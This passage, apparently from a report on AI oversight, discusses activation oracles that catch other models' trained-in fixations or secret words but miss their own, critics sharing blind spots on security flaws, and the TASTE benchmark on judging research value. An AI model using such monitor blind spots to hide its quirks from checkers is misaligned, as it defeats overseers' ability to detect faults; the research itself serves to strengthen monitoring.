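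One experiment found a blind spot that a checker shared with the model it checked, although the checker did not review written work. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes how Fornasiere and colleagues studied *activation oracles*, models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word.

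The result is a reason not to build a checker from the model it checks. But the researchers trained these quirks into the models on purpose, and an oracle reads a model's activity rather than its finished work, so we can't assume that an ordinary critic would overlook a false theorem or a faulty program in the same way.

A more direct test would have several models write programs or papers, and have a critic based on each model review all of the work. If shared blind spots matter, each critic should do worse on its own model's errors than the other critics do on those same errors. Comparing one critic's results across different models' work would not be enough, because some models make errors that are harder for every critic to find.

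Using a critic from another company may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it, since critics from several companies all missed the same 23 security flaws in real software projects.

### Finding a slip and judging research

A reviewer also has to decide whether research is worth doing, because a paper can be free of errors and still be pointless. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this judgement about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. For each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to choose the one that a researcher preferred.

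In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. All the other models they tested scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

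Opus 5 did far better when one of two research plans contained a planted flaw. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, it chose the sounder plan in both presentation orders 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The two tests used different plans and scoring, but their results suggest that spotting a flaw in a method and judging the value of a project are separate skills. A high detection rate on planted errors is no evidence of skill at judging a project's value.

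#### How solid is the human figure?

The answer key in *TASTE* consists of researchers' opinions instead of planted errors, and researchers often disagree. Before they discussed the proposals with a colleague, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. It is also an estimate, based on drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

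The models' results are imprecise too. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank models with similar scores.

Part of Fable 5's shortfall comes from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, which the instructions said not to do. Models did this especially when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

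A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A funder or supervisor would spend much longer on a serious proposal, so the test measures quick judgements.
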